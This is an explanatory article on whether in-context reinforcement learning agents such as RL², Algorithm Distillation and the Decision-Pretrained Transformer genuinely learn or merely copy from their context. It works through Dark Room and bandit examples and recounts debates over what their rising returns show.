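# Whether in-context reinforcement learning agents learn to learn or copy from their context window

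## What an in-context reinforcement learning agent is

An in-context reinforcement learning agent is a model that improves at a task through trial and error while its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. It improves because its input includes a record of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed in its earlier attempts. Researchers have trained such agents since 2016, many of them on simulated mazes and simple problems of choosing between gambles, and the agents' scores rise with practice much as an ordinary learning program's do. Researchers have not settled what causes this improvement. In *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer*, Schmied, Paischer and colleagues (2024) gave such an agent a searchable store of its past experience, and wrote that it was still unclear how far an agent of this kind "learns to learn in context or copies from its context".

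### States, rewards and what the agent cannot see

The vocabulary comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets it out. An agent, which makes decisions, interacts with an environment, which is everything else. At each time step the agent receives the current state of the environment and picks an action; one step later it receives a number, the reward, together with the next state. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks, usually a probability for each available action in each state. Many tasks break into episodes, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze, and the environment resets after each one. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, in the simplest case

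$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T,$$

where $T$ is the last step of the episode. Often a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward specifies what the agent should achieve and leaves open how: a chess program gets a reward for winning the game, and none for capturing pieces along the way.

Much of the research uses a small test world called Dark Room. The version in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is a nine-by-nine grid with one goal cell. The agent starts each 20-step episode in the centre. It can step in four directions or stand still, and it earns a reward of 1 whenever it is at the goal. It observes only its own coordinates, so it cannot see the goal even from the next cell.

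Dark Room is therefore partially observable. A full state contains everything about the past that affects the future, but the coordinates leave out the position of the goal, which determines where the agent will receive reward. An agent that chose its actions from its current coordinates alone would do no better in its tenth episode than in its first, but one that also remembered where it had received reward could walk straight back there.

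Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, extended this picture to families of tasks. They treat an agent facing a task drawn from a family as acting in one large partially observable environment, where the hidden part is which task it has been given. They hypothesised that the network's internal activity serves as a belief state, a running summary of what the history implies about the hidden part.

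### Changing the weights or reading a longer history

An ordinary reinforcement learning program keeps what it learns in its weights. In the simplest scheme it takes some experience $\tau$, computes how a small change in each weight would alter a measure of error $\mathcal{L}$, and moves the weights $\theta$ a short way in the direction that lowers the error:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta;\tau),$$

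with $\alpha$ setting the size of the move. An in-context agent leaves $\theta$ alone and puts the experience into its input. Its policy has the form $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t)$, where $o_t$ is the current observation and $C_t$ the context, and only $C_t$ grows or changes as the agent practises. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, draw the boundary of the field along this line. An agent that fine-tunes its weights during the test falls outside it, however quickly it adapts.

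Most recent agents are transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence, here of observations, actions and rewards. At each position it combines information from earlier positions, giving more weight to those whose contents are more relevant to the current one. This operation is called attention. The computation it requires grows with the square of the sequence length, so the model can take in only a limited stretch at once, called its context window. Laskin and colleagues kept the most recent steps in the window and dropped the oldest as new ones arrived. The agents of 2016 were recurrent networks, which carry forward a fixed-size hidden state and update it at every step instead of looking back through a window.

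Neither design determines what the agent does with its history. Attention can retrieve an earlier action for the model to repeat. It can also retrieve the coordinates where a reward appeared, or supply the inputs for a longer calculation whose answer does not appear in the history.

Not every response to context counts as reinforcement learning. Run and Ding require the context to contain evidence that the model uses to change its later decisions in a way that suits the task. Laskin and colleagues also distinguish between learning from supplied demonstrations, such as worked examples a user gives a language model, and learning from the agent's own behaviour. An agent that learns from its own behaviour has to produce the evidence as well as use it, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict, giving up some immediate reward.

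### RL²: reward added up over many episodes

Three training recipes published between 2016 and 2023 are the origin of the methods still in use. The oldest trains the agent by reinforcement learning on a long succession of tasks and lets its memory run on from one episode to the next. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, called the stretch of several episodes that an agent spends on one task a trial. Training goes as follows:

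1. Draw a task $M$ at random from a distribution $\rho$ of tasks, and clear the network's hidden state.
2. Let the agent act for $n$ episodes. At every step its input includes the new state, its last action, the reward for that action and a flag that marks the end of an episode.
3. Carry the hidden state over whenever an episode ends, while the position in the environment resets.
4. After the trial, clear the hidden state and draw another task. From time to time, adjust the weights with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

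The quantity to maximise is the expected discounted reward over the whole trial,

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim \rho}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{nT-1} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

for $n$ episodes of $T$ steps each. Summing over the trial, rather than over a single episode, is what makes exploration pay. In one of their tasks the agent had to find a target in a maze whose layout stayed fixed for the trial; it earned 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 at every step. The best strategy is to search the maze efficiently in the first episode and to go directly to the target in the later ones. No term in the objective mentions exploration. As the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the need for it is implicit in the goal of a high total over all the episodes.

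Learning then happens at two speeds, which is why "RL" is squared in the title. The weights change slowly, across tasks, and store what the tasks have in common, while the hidden state changes at every step and stores what the agent has learned about the current task.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, arrived at nearly the same method in the same month. They placed it in the older tradition of meta-learning, or learning to learn, in which a system meets a series of related tasks and improves faster on each new one than it did on earlier ones. In their set-up, the reward is an input to the network and also drives the algorithm that tunes the weights. An agent trained this way must explore from the start, because all its experience comes from its own actions.

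### Algorithm Distillation: predicting the next action of a learner

Laskin and colleagues removed the trial and error from the training of the network and replaced it with imitation. Algorithm Distillation (AD) begins with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the source, which trains a separate agent from scratch on each of $N$ tasks. The researchers save everything that happens along the way. The result is $N$ learning histories, each running from clumsy early episodes to competent late ones. A transformer then learns to predict every action in these histories from what came before it, by minimising

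$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{\text{steps } t} -\log P_\theta\!\left(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t},\, o_{i,t}\right).$$

Here $a_{i,t}$ is the action the source agent took at step $t$ of its training on task $i$, $o_{i,t}$ is its observation at that step, and $h_{i,t}$ is the history of observations, actions and rewards before that step. The loss is small when the transformer gives high probability to the source agent's actions. Whole histories are too long for the context window, so training uses random contiguous segments of them, each long enough to span several episodes.

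The case for expecting this training to produce a learning algorithm rests on the order of the data, in which the source agent's policy improves over time. Laskin and colleagues argue that to predict the agent's next action well, a model must infer from the context how good the policy currently is and how the next round of learning will improve it. They conclude that the model must acquire what they call a policy improvement operator. A model trained with the same loss on records of finished experts would have no improvement to imitate, and a context window much shorter than an episode would hide the improvement.

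The loss, however, does not favour good actions. The model is trained to predict the source agent's blunders in its first episode as much as its faultless moves in its last, and reward is just another item in the sequence that the model may use or ignore. Schmied and colleagues therefore object that a model trained to predict next actions cannot learn what an action is worth, and that it may end up repeating poor ones. The objection is stronger when the source policy improves slowly, as it often does in ordinary training. Neighbouring episodes then differ little, so a model that simply continued the behaviour in its window would already predict many actions correctly, and only the remaining error would push it towards anything more like learning. Laskin and colleagues also tried keeping only every tenth episode of the histories, which fits more improvement into the same window.

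An AD model never acts during training, so it never explores. It learns to imitate the source agents' behavior, including their exploration. It has to gather information through its own actions only when researchers run it on a new task.

### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer: predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, kept the supervised training and changed the target. Each training example for their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) has three parts: a dataset $D$ of interactions with some task, a query state $s_{\text{query}}$ from the same task, and the optimal action $a^\star$ in that state. The model sees the first two and must predict the third. Training minimises

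$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{n} -\log M_\theta\!\left(a^\star \mid s_{\text{query}},\, D_j\right)\right],$$

where $D_j$ contains the first $j$ interactions in the dataset, so that the model practises with little evidence as well as with much.

The interactions in $D$ can come from any source, such as random moves, an expert, or a run of another algorithm. The labels are harder to get, since someone must know the best action in every training task. In an artificial problem the designer can often compute it, but elsewhere a conventional algorithm has to solve the task first. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) points to this as a practical difference from AD. With optimal labels, a model can learn from contexts that a random policy collected, whereas a model trained to imitate the next action in the record needs a record worth imitating.

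When the contexts are random, a model that copied actions from them would predict the label $a^\star$ badly, so training pushes it to use the rewards instead. It may still use them in a very simple way, by finding where a reward occurred and heading there.

A DPT never explores during training either, and its loss does not reward gathering information. Exploration at test time comes from uncertainty in its predictions. A bandit, for example, is a task with an unchanging state and several options, called arms, whose average payoffs are unknown. If there are five arms and their average payoffs all come from the same distribution, each arm is best in a fifth of the training tasks. With no evidence, the prediction with the lowest expected loss therefore gives each arm a probability of one fifth, and an agent that draws its actions from this prediction will try different arms. As results accumulate,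 the probabilities should concentrate on the best arm, and the agent should gradually stop experimenting. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a mismatch between the training datasets, which came from other policies, and the data at test time, which the model must collect itself.

### The standard test and its first interpretation

All three recipes are tested in the same way. The experimenter picks a held-out task, one not used in training, freezes the weights and starts the agent with an empty context or a cleared memory. As the agent acts, each step is added to that context or memory. The experimenter then plots the return of each episode against the number of episodes so far, averaged over many tasks and usually over several separately trained models. Laskin and colleagues followed their agents for 1,000 episodes in Dark Room. Schmied and colleagues used a ten-by-ten version of the room, trained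 on 80 goal positions, held out the other 20 and ran 40 episodes on each of those. Such held-out tasks have the same layout, moves and reward rule as the training tasks and differ only in which cell holds the goal.

A curve that rises under these conditions indicates that the agent is using its own experience to improve. The weights are frozen, so gradient updates cannot explain the rise, and nobody supplied a demonstration. Laskin and colleagues also chose environments in which the observation does not reveal the task, so that a fixed skill from training would not be enough. Improvement from one's own experience of reward is close to the ordinary definition of reinforcement learning. Duan and colleagues accordingly described the network's activations as the state of a "fast" learning algorithm whose program is stored in the weights. Wang and colleagues wrote that the dynamics of their network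 "implement a second, quite separate RL procedure".

Part of this reading depends on a broad definition of "algorithm". Laskin and colleagues formally define one as any policy that takes as input a history long enough to span several rounds of learning. An agent that searched Dark Room at random until it found a reward, and then always returned to the same coordinates, would satisfy that definition.

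Run and Ding give the hypothesis in its current form, which is more careful. A model with fixed weights, they write, can carry out something like a learning update within its forward pass, the single run of computation that turns an input into an output. What they require of a successful agent is weaker: some computation with the same effect as revising a belief about the task,

$$b_{\text{new}}(\xi) \;\propto\; b_{\text{old}}(\xi)\cdot \Pr(r, o' \mid o, a, \xi).$$

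The symbol $\xi$ stands for what distinguishes one task from another. The belief $b$ starts from how common each task is. In each recorded step, action $a$ at observation $o$ led to reward $r$ and next observation $o'$. The update multiplies the belief in each task by the probability of that outcome under that task, then rescales the beliefs to sum to one. In Dark Room, $\xi$ is the goal's cell. Each unrewarded visit to a cell rules that cell out, and the first reward identifies the goal. The agent then has nothing more to learn about the task and only needs to remember the goal's position and know how to reach it.

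Run and Ding also warn that a transformer can do well on held-out tasks without any in-context reinforcement learning, and they propose a sharper test. The experimenter keeps the current observation the same, swaps the context for a different valid one, and checks whether the action probabilities move in the direction the new context implies and whether the change raises the return. An agent that ignored its history would fail, but one that only looked up the rewarded coordinates would pass, because it would head north-east if the context recorded a reward in the north-east corner of the room and south-west if the reward was in the south-west corner.

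## How copying, recognising a task and learning a new one differ

An agent that passes Run and Ding's context-swapping test must be using its history, but it could do so in very different ways. Dark Room is small enough to illustrate four of them. Suppose the agent's window holds one successful episode, in which it wandered left, doubled back and eventually reached a goal in the top right corner.

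Replay is repeating an action, or a whole trajectory, because it appears in the context, regardless of the reward it earned. If the recorded trajectory goes left and then doubles back, a replaying agent does the same. Its choices also stay the same if the experimenter changes every recorded reward of 1 to 0 and every 0 to 1.

Recall is reading a fact about the current task from the context and acting on it with a skill stored in the weights. Here the fact is the goal's coordinates and the skill is walking to a given cell. A recalling agent goes straight to the corner even though its record contains only the roundabout route. Until it has found the goal, it has no coordinates to recall, and twenty unrewarded visits to the left half of the room do not make it more likely to search the right half.

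In task inference, an agent uses its context to work out which task it faces from a familiar family of tasks. If it is looking for a hidden goal in a room, each unrewarded visit rules out a possible location, so it searches where it has not yet been. Its search also depends on the tasks it trained on. If the goals in training were always along the walls, it will skip the middle of the room, while an agent with the same context but trained on goals throughout the room will search there too.

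An agent with a general learning rule can use experience and reward to improve even on kinds of task that were absent from training. Suppose the experimenter rewires the controls in a way never seen in training, so that "left" moves the agent up and "up" moves it right. An agent that relies on recall may know where the goal is and still fail to get there. One that can only choose among 81 goal positions has no way to revise its assumptions about the controls. An agent with a general learning rule would find out which presses lead to reward and improve with practice, though perhaps slowly.

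| | Recorded rewards flipped | Only a detour on record | Controls rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Same choices as before | Repeats the detour | Repeats old presses, good or bad |
| Recall | Heads for a cell that now has a recorded reward | Goes straight to the goal | Keeps missing a goal it has located |
| Task inference | Acts on the familiar task that best fits the altered record | Goes straight to the goal | Keeps acting as if in a familiar room |
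| General learning rule | Turns against what it preferred | Shortens the route, perhaps over several episodes | Improves with practice |

An agent can combine these behaviours, so no single column of the table is enough to identify what it is doing. For example, an agent that repeats only runs that earned a reward will respond to the flip but still follow the detour. It will also improve with rewired controls, provided that every episode starts in the same place and the same presses have the same effects. By the definition above, it has a general learning rule, though a very crude one.

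Research on transformers outside reinforcement learning makes similar distinctions. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) describes transitions between memorisation, task identification and "general learning-to-learn" as the model or the number of training tasks grows. Memorisation here means storing the training tasks in the weights rather than copying from the context. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) divides the behaviour of trained models into four algorithmic phases and traces the circuits behind them, including a "task recognition head".

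### A two-armed bandit worked through

A two-armed bandit shows exactly how replay and inference differ. Arms A and B give a reward of 1 with fixed but unknown probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, and a reward of 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent has pulled A six times and been rewarded twice, and has pulled B twice and been rewarded both times.

Thompson sampling chooses each arm with the probability, given the evidence, that it is the better one. To calculate this, one needs a prior, a statement of how likely each value of $p$ was before any pulls. With a uniform prior all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After $s$ wins and $f$ losses, the probability density of $p$ is then proportional to $p^s(1-p)^f$, which is the Beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $f+1$. For the two arms,

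$$p_A \sim \text{Beta}(3,5), \qquad p_B \sim \text{Beta}(3,1).$$

Their means are 3/8 and 3/4. The density of Beta(3,1) is $3p^2$, so the probability that $p_B$ falls below some number $x$ is $x^3$. Averaging over the possible values of $p_A$ gives

$$\Pr(p_B < p_A) = \mathbb{E}\left[p_A^3\right] = \frac{3\cdot 4\cdot 5}{8\cdot 9\cdot 10} = \frac{1}{12}.$$

Thompson sampling therefore picks B with probability 11/12. An agent that copies the frequencies in its context picks B a quarter of the time, because B accounts for two of the eight recorded pulls.

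If every reward is flipped, arm A has four wins in six pulls and arm B has none in two, so the distributions become Beta(5,3) and Beta(1,3). This replaces $p$ with $1-p$ on both arms, which reverses their order. The probability that B is better falls to 1/12, but the copier still picks B a quarter of the time.

The copier does not improve on average either. After its next pull, the expected share of B in the record is $(2+\tfrac14)/9$, which is still one quarter. Individual runs drift towards one arm or the other by luck, but these drifts cancel out over many runs. If a bandit agent starts with an empty context and its reward, averaged over many runs, rises, that is good evidence against pure replay. Replay is a better explanation when something else fills the context with good behaviour, such as a demonstration or a filter that keeps only the best episodes.

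*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested Google's Gemma2 language models on ten-armed bandits, distinguishing the arm that appeared most often in the context from the tried arm with the best rewards (A and B in the example above). The version with 2 billion parameters came close to the copier. It showed a strong "frequency bias", meaning that the more often an arm appeared, the more certain the model's choice of it became, even when its rewards were poor. The version with 27 billion parameters chose the frequent arm only 14% of the time, and its choices became less certain with repetition. However, it was greedy, settling on the best of the arms it had already tried and leaving others untested.

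The flip cannot tell Thompson sampling from greed, because a greedy agent also moves from B to A. Nor does it show how wide a family of tasks the agent has in mind. The uniform prior is itself an assumption about the family, namely that any pair of payoffs is as likely as any other. Suppose that training had contained only two bandits, equally common: a poor one where A pays with probability 0.4 and B with 0.3, and a rich one where A pays with 0.8 and B with 0.9. The original record fits the poor bandit better, by

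$$\frac{0.4^2\cdot 0.6^4\cdot 0.3^2}{0.8^2\cdot 0.2^4\cdot 0.9^2} = \frac{9}{4}.$$

The agent should therefore assign probability 9/13 to the poor bandit, where A is the better arm. Thompson sampling over this family picks B with probability 4/13, about 31%, even though B has won every time. That is close to the copier's 25%, so this one choice does little to distinguish the two. Flipping the rewards distinguishes them again, because the agent's probability of picking B drops to about 3.5% while the copier's stays at 25%.

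### What the published definitions leave open

Laskin and colleagues define an algorithm too broadly to separate these agents. Even the frequency copier meets their definition, since it takes in the whole history, discards the rewards and returns the proportion of each action. They also describe in-context learning in general as "the ability to infer tasks from context", which is closer to task inference than to a general learning rule.

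*Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024) borrows a more elaborate distinction from psychology, in which declarative memory holds facts and events a person can consciously recall and procedural memory holds skills such as riding a bicycle. The paper classifies an agent's memory by multiplying the number of training environments by the number of episodes in each. The memory is declarative if the product is 1 and procedural if it is greater.

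A Dark Room agent might find the goal in its first episode and walk back to it in the second. Cherepanov and colleagues give the position of an object as one example of declarative knowledge, but by the count this agent's memory is procedural, because it has carried the position from one episode to another. The count describes the experiment, so it is the same whether the agent replays its route, recalls the goal or runs a general learning rule. Cherepanov and colleagues do allow that, where an agent must use its interaction history within a single task, one may also class that part of its memory as declarative.

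Their distinction between short-term and long-term memory is more useful here, because it depends on the agent as well as the task. Suppose a Dark Room agent receives its first reward at step 15 and needs the goal's position again at step 41, when the third episode begins. The distance between the event and its use is 27 steps, counting both ends. An agent whose window holds at least 27 steps needs only short-term memory. An agent with a shorter window needs long-term memory, which means carrying the information some other way, such as in a recurrent hidden state. Cherepanov and colleagues warn that agents can seem to have long-term memory when the relevant event is still inside the window. To rule this out, they set the window shorter than the smallest distance over which the task requires recall.

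### Remembering a cue and crediting an action

Cherepanov and colleagues treat memory and credit assignment (working out which earlier actions made a later reward possible) as one ability, since both connect events across time. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) had argued for separating the two in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, and defined a separate length for each.

The memory length of a reward is the smallest number $n$ such that the last $n$ observations predict the expected reward as well as the full history does. They define a matching length for predicting the next observation, and prove that an optimal policy never needs to remember further back than the longer of the two. Credit assignment looks forward instead. Let $G_n^\pi(h,a)$ be the expected reward over the next $n$ steps if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$ and then follows policy $\pi$, and let $a^*$ be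 an action with the highest long-run value. The credit assignment length is

$$c(h;\pi) = \min\left\{n : G_n^\pi(h,a^*) > G_n^\pi(h,a') \text{ for every non-greedy } a'\right\},$$

that is, how many steps must pass before the best action starts to pay more than the inferior ones. A non-greedy action here is one with a lower long-run value. For a whole task, Ni and colleagues take the longest such delay that a policy meets, and then the smallest value of this among the optimal policies.

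Two versions of a maze show that memory length and credit assignment length can differ. In the Passive T-Maze, the agent starts at one end of a corridor, where it sees a cue showing which of two goals at the far end gives a reward. It must walk down the corridor and turn towards that goal. Any step that puts it behind schedule brings a small penalty immediately, so the credit assignment length is 1, while the memory length is the whole episode. An agent that forgets the cue can only guess, and gets an average reward of 0.5 instead of 1.

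In the Active T-Maze, the cue is one step to the left of the start, so the agent has to step away from the goals to see it. That step affects the reward only at the end of the episode, so the credit assignment length, like the memory length, is the whole episode.

Ni and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on both the passive and active mazes. In the passive maze, the transformers succeeded with memory lengths up to 1,500 steps, whereas the LSTMs began to fail at 250. In the active maze, both kinds of network failed at 250. Transformers were better at credit assignment over about 100 steps, and extra layers helped at that distance, but neither using a transformer nor adding layers was enough to solve the longer active mazes. Poor memory cannot explain the transformers' failure, since the same architecture remembered a cue for six times as long in the passive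 maze. The returns showed that the agents reached the junction, so difficulty getting there cannot explain the failure either.

These agents learned through ordinary weight changes, so the experiment does not measure credit assignment inside a context window. It does show how much recall can achieve without credit assignment. Returning to a known goal in Dark Room resembles the passive maze because the agent has already learned in training how to walk to a cell, and the context only has to supply the position. A general learning rule would also have to use the record alone to connect a reward with an action that may have come many steps earlier.

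### When inferring the task amounts to learning

The contrast between remembering and learning is partly false, because all learning uses memory. The Thompson sampler above stores only four counts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning program stores its experience in its weights. A harder objection is that, if the family of tasks is broad enough, an agent that infers which task it faces may be indistinguishable from one that learns.

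Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, worked out why. They begin with prediction. Training draws a task $\theta$ with probability $P(\theta)$, generates a sequence $\tau$ from it, and charges the predictor $\pi$ a loss of $-\log \pi(\tau)$. The predictor never sees $\theta$. Its average loss therefore depends only on how often each sequence occurs across all the tasks together:

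$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log \pi(\tau), \qquad P(\tau) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(\tau\mid\theta).$$

This is smallest when $\pi$ equals $P$. To predict the next item $x_t$ from $P$, given the items $x_{<t}$ before it, is to compute

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid\theta, x_{<t}).$$

Each task contributes its own prediction, weighted by how probable the task is given the evidence so far. A network that reaches the minimum of the loss behaves as if it carried out this Bayesian update, even though nobody programmed it to. It does so because training has computed the results in advance and stored them in the network's weights. Ortega and colleagues call this amortised inference.

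They illustrate it with a coin of unknown bias. Under a uniform prior, the probability that the next toss is heads after $n_H$ heads in $t$ tosses is $(n_H+1)/(t+2)$. The same formula gives the means of 3/8 and 3/4 for the two arms above. An ideal predictor needs to store only the numbers of heads and tails. Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 LSTM cells on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The states formed a lattice closely resembling the one the two counts would form.

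Suppose a network must predict, at every step, what an expert who knew the task would do, while its own actions determine what it observes. The best prediction gives each action the probability that the expert would take it, given the evidence so far. An agent that samples its actions from this prediction is doing Thompson sampling. Lee and colleagues' DPT has the same prediction target, although its training contexts come from policies other than its own.

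In the derivation, the agent must treat the outcomes of its actions as evidence about the task, but not the fact that it took them, since it chose them without knowing which task it was in. Otherwise it would treat its own choices as if an expert had made them. In records of experts, however, an action's frequency is evidence that it is good, so copying frequent actions is sound inference, and training on these records teaches a network to do it. When the network's context later contains its own early mistakes, it may copy those too.

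In the extreme case that Ortega and colleagues describe, the family of hypotheses contains every program that a universal computer can run, and a program $l$ bits long has prior probability $2^{-l}$. An agent that inferred its task perfectly over this family would learn any computable pattern, so it would be hard to deny that it had a general learning rule. Inference does not turn into learning at any obvious point between the 81 goal positions of Dark Room and the set of all programs.

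In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on tasks where they could compute the optimal answer. They trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, in episodes of 20 steps, and compared them with Bayes-optimal agents. On a bandit, a Bayes-optimal agent gets the highest expected reward possible under the prior, which is a stricter standard than Thompson sampling. The trained networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the Bayes-optimal agents, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour.

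They then compared internal states by fitting mappings in both directions between each network and the optimal agent, and testing whether the mapped states produced the same outputs. States mapped from the network to the optimal agent did so with almost no error, but states mapped the other way did not always. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks keep more information than they need. For predicting a coin, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads require the same state, but a network may store them separately. The comparison of states is weak evidence on its own, because even untrained networks scored well on it in the bandits, since a large random network tends to give every history its own state. The match in outputs between the trained networks and the optimal agent is stronger evidence. *Meta-learned models of cognition* later set out a research programme in psychology based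 on the finding that meta-learning can produce Bayes-optimal learners.

Ortega and colleagues state that all of this requires the true task to belong to the training class and the network to reach the minimum of the loss. For inputs unlike those in training, including longer sequences, the result depends on how well the network generalises. They list generalisation beyond the training class as an open problem, and know of no adequate formal language for comparing classes of tasks. Mikulik and colleagues tested their agents on tasks from the training distribution, with optimal solutions simple enough to compute. Their results are strong evidence for task inference, but they don't show that a network would adapt to rewired controls. It is therefore useful to ask how broad a trained agent's family of tasks is and how its performance changes at the edge of that family.

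### The 2020 dispute

Users of the forum LessWrong argued about this in 2020. *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* summarised an interview with Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, whose group had used reinforcement learning to train recurrent networks on series of related tasks. To the group's apparent surprise, the networks began running a second reinforcement learning algorithm of their own. Botvinick held that this requires only a system with memory, weights trained by reinforcement learning, and a sequence of similar tasks. Some readers took the report as evidence for mesa-optimisation, the idea that training can produce a model that is itself an optimiser, possibly with different aims.

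Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the result was "extremely basic RL theory". In a bandit the agent cannot see which arm is best, so any good policy has to depend on past rewards, and one should expect successful training to find such a policy. Shah thought the phrase "learning algorithm" was as reasonable as "conditioning on observations", but complained that readers had changed their minds over something they could have predicted. Another participant agreed that the result was not evidence about the internal structure of models.

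One commenter in the same thread suggested that the networks had learned a simple heuristic: nine times in ten, choose the option with the highest reward over the last ten steps, and otherwise choose at random. Another replied that this rule is suboptimal and that researchers in the field argue for amortised Bayesian inference, citing Ortega and colleagues. On two-armed bandits, the results of Mikulik and colleagues support the second view, since a rule that kept choosing at random a tenth of the time would get less reward than their networks did. Shah's point holds in either case, because a network that had learned only to infer its task within a familiar family of bandits would get just as much reward.

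## Dark Room: improvement that one remembered goal could explain

Algorithm Distillation (AD) reopened this argument in 2022. Its agents had never acted during training, yet their returns rose with practice on new tasks. Some readers concluded that the transformer had become a mesa-optimizer, a model that is itself an optimizer, because it seemed to run a reinforcement learning algorithm internally. Sam Marks replied that an agent could get the same results by remembering one position on a grid.

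### The rooms and the water maze

Laskin and colleagues set three conditions for their environments. Each had to support many tasks, the observation could not give the task away, and episodes had to be short enough for several to fit in a transformer's window. Atari games failed the last condition, because an episode can run to thousands of steps. The tasks within each of the chosen environments differ only in where things are:

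| Environment | What varies between tasks | Start | Steps per episode | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | Goal, in one of 81 cells | Centre | 20 | 1 for every step at the goal |
| Dark Room (Hard) | Goal, in one of 289 cells | Centre | 20 | 1, once per episode |
| Dark Key-to-Door | Key and door, 81 × 81 = 6,561 pairs | Random | 50 | 1 for the key, then 1 for the door |
| Watermaze | Hidden platform, anywhere in the maze | Centre | 50 | 1 for reaching the platform |

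In Key-to-Door, the key and the door are both invisible, and the agent gets a reward at the door only after it has found the key. Watermaze is a three-dimensional simulation based on a classic test of spatial memory in animals. The agent receives colour images of 72 by 96 pixels instead of coordinates, chooses among eight movements, and can use patterns on the walls to orient itself.

For the dark rooms, Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 learning histories from A3C, a standard algorithm, running 100 copies of the agent in parallel. Dark Room has only 81 possible goals, so this is about 25 histories per goal. For Watermaze, they collected 4,000 histories from DQN, another standard algorithm, with 16 copies.

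The paper compared AD with three alternatives. The first was the source algorithm, which learned each test task from scratch. The second was RL², trained for a billion steps and treated as an approximate upper bound. The third was Expert Distillation (ED), which used the same transformer, multi-episode window and loss as AD, but was trained only on records of agents that had already mastered their tasks.

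Laskin and colleagues then ran the trained models for 1,000 episodes in the dark rooms and 160 in Watermaze, averaging over five separately trained models with 20 test runs each. AD improved in every environment. It matched RL²'s final performance in the dark rooms and came within 13% of it in Watermaze. AD also needed far fewer steps than the source algorithm, which eventually scored slightly higher. ED's returns stayed flat or fell everywhere except Key-to-Door, where they rose slightly.

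According to Laskin and colleagues, high returns in Dark Room suggested credit assignment, success in the Hard version showed that the model had learned to explore, and the Key-to-Door results showed that it could generalise to new combinations.

### Marks's objection

The objection has six steps:

1. Tasks in Dark Room differ only in the position of the goal.
2. Within a task, the goal stays in the same place from one episode to the next.
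3. The window records coordinates next to rewards, so a single rewarded step reveals where the goal is.
4. An agent can therefore do well with a two-part rule: if the window contains a reward, go to the place where it occurred; otherwise, wander.
5. Training on learning histories probably teaches this rule, since the source agents wander at first and head for the goal later.
6. High returns in Dark Room are therefore no evidence of a general reinforcement learning algorithm.

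Anyone can check the claims about the room against its description. Marks strongly believed the claim about what training teaches, but it is a guess, and the conclusion does not depend on it. If a simple rule would produce the same returns, the returns cannot show that the agent has learned anything more elaborate, even if it has.

Marks expected the trained models to follow a slightly more complex version of the rule. They might move to a different part of the room after an episode without reward. They might also act more clumsily when the history in their context window looked like a beginner's, because clumsy play in the training histories is followed by more clumsy play.

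An agent can follow the two-part rule by recall, without assigning credit within its context window, so high returns in Dark Room are weak evidence that it can assign credit there.

### What the rule would score

The nine columns of Dark Room lie 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps from the centre, and so do the nine rows. The average distance from the centre to a randomly placed goal is therefore

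$$2 \times \frac{2(1+2+3+4)}{9} = \frac{40}{9} \approx 4.4 \text{ steps}.$$

An agent that walks straight to the goal and stays there earns a reward on about 16 of the 20 steps on average (15.6 if rewards begin on the step after it arrives, 16.5 if the arriving step also counts). No agent can do better. An agent with the two-part rule achieves this once it has found the goal, so an agent running a sophisticated learning algorithm could at best match it from then on.

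The agents search differently, but the search is short. Without its centre cell, the room divides into four blocks of 4 × 5 cells, arranged like the sails of a windmill, and each block contains one neighbour of the centre. An agent can cover a block in one 20-step episode, so a perfect searcher needs at most four episodes to find any goal. An agent moving at random might need dozens of episodes to reach a corner. Both would find almost any goal long before a 1,000-episode test ended.

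Nor does a smooth curve imply gradual learning. Suppose that a wandering agent has a 10% chance of finding the goal in each episode, and that it scores nothing before then and 16 in every episode afterwards. Each run then consists of one jump. The average over many runs after $k$ episodes is

$$16\,(1 - 0.9^k),$$

which rises smoothly to about 10 after ten episodes and 15 after thirty. Real goals vary in how hard they are to find, which would stretch the curve out further.

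The rule also works with a short window, because every return to the goal adds a new record of where the goal is. Laskin and colleagues found that AD needed only two to four episodes of context to become nearly optimal.

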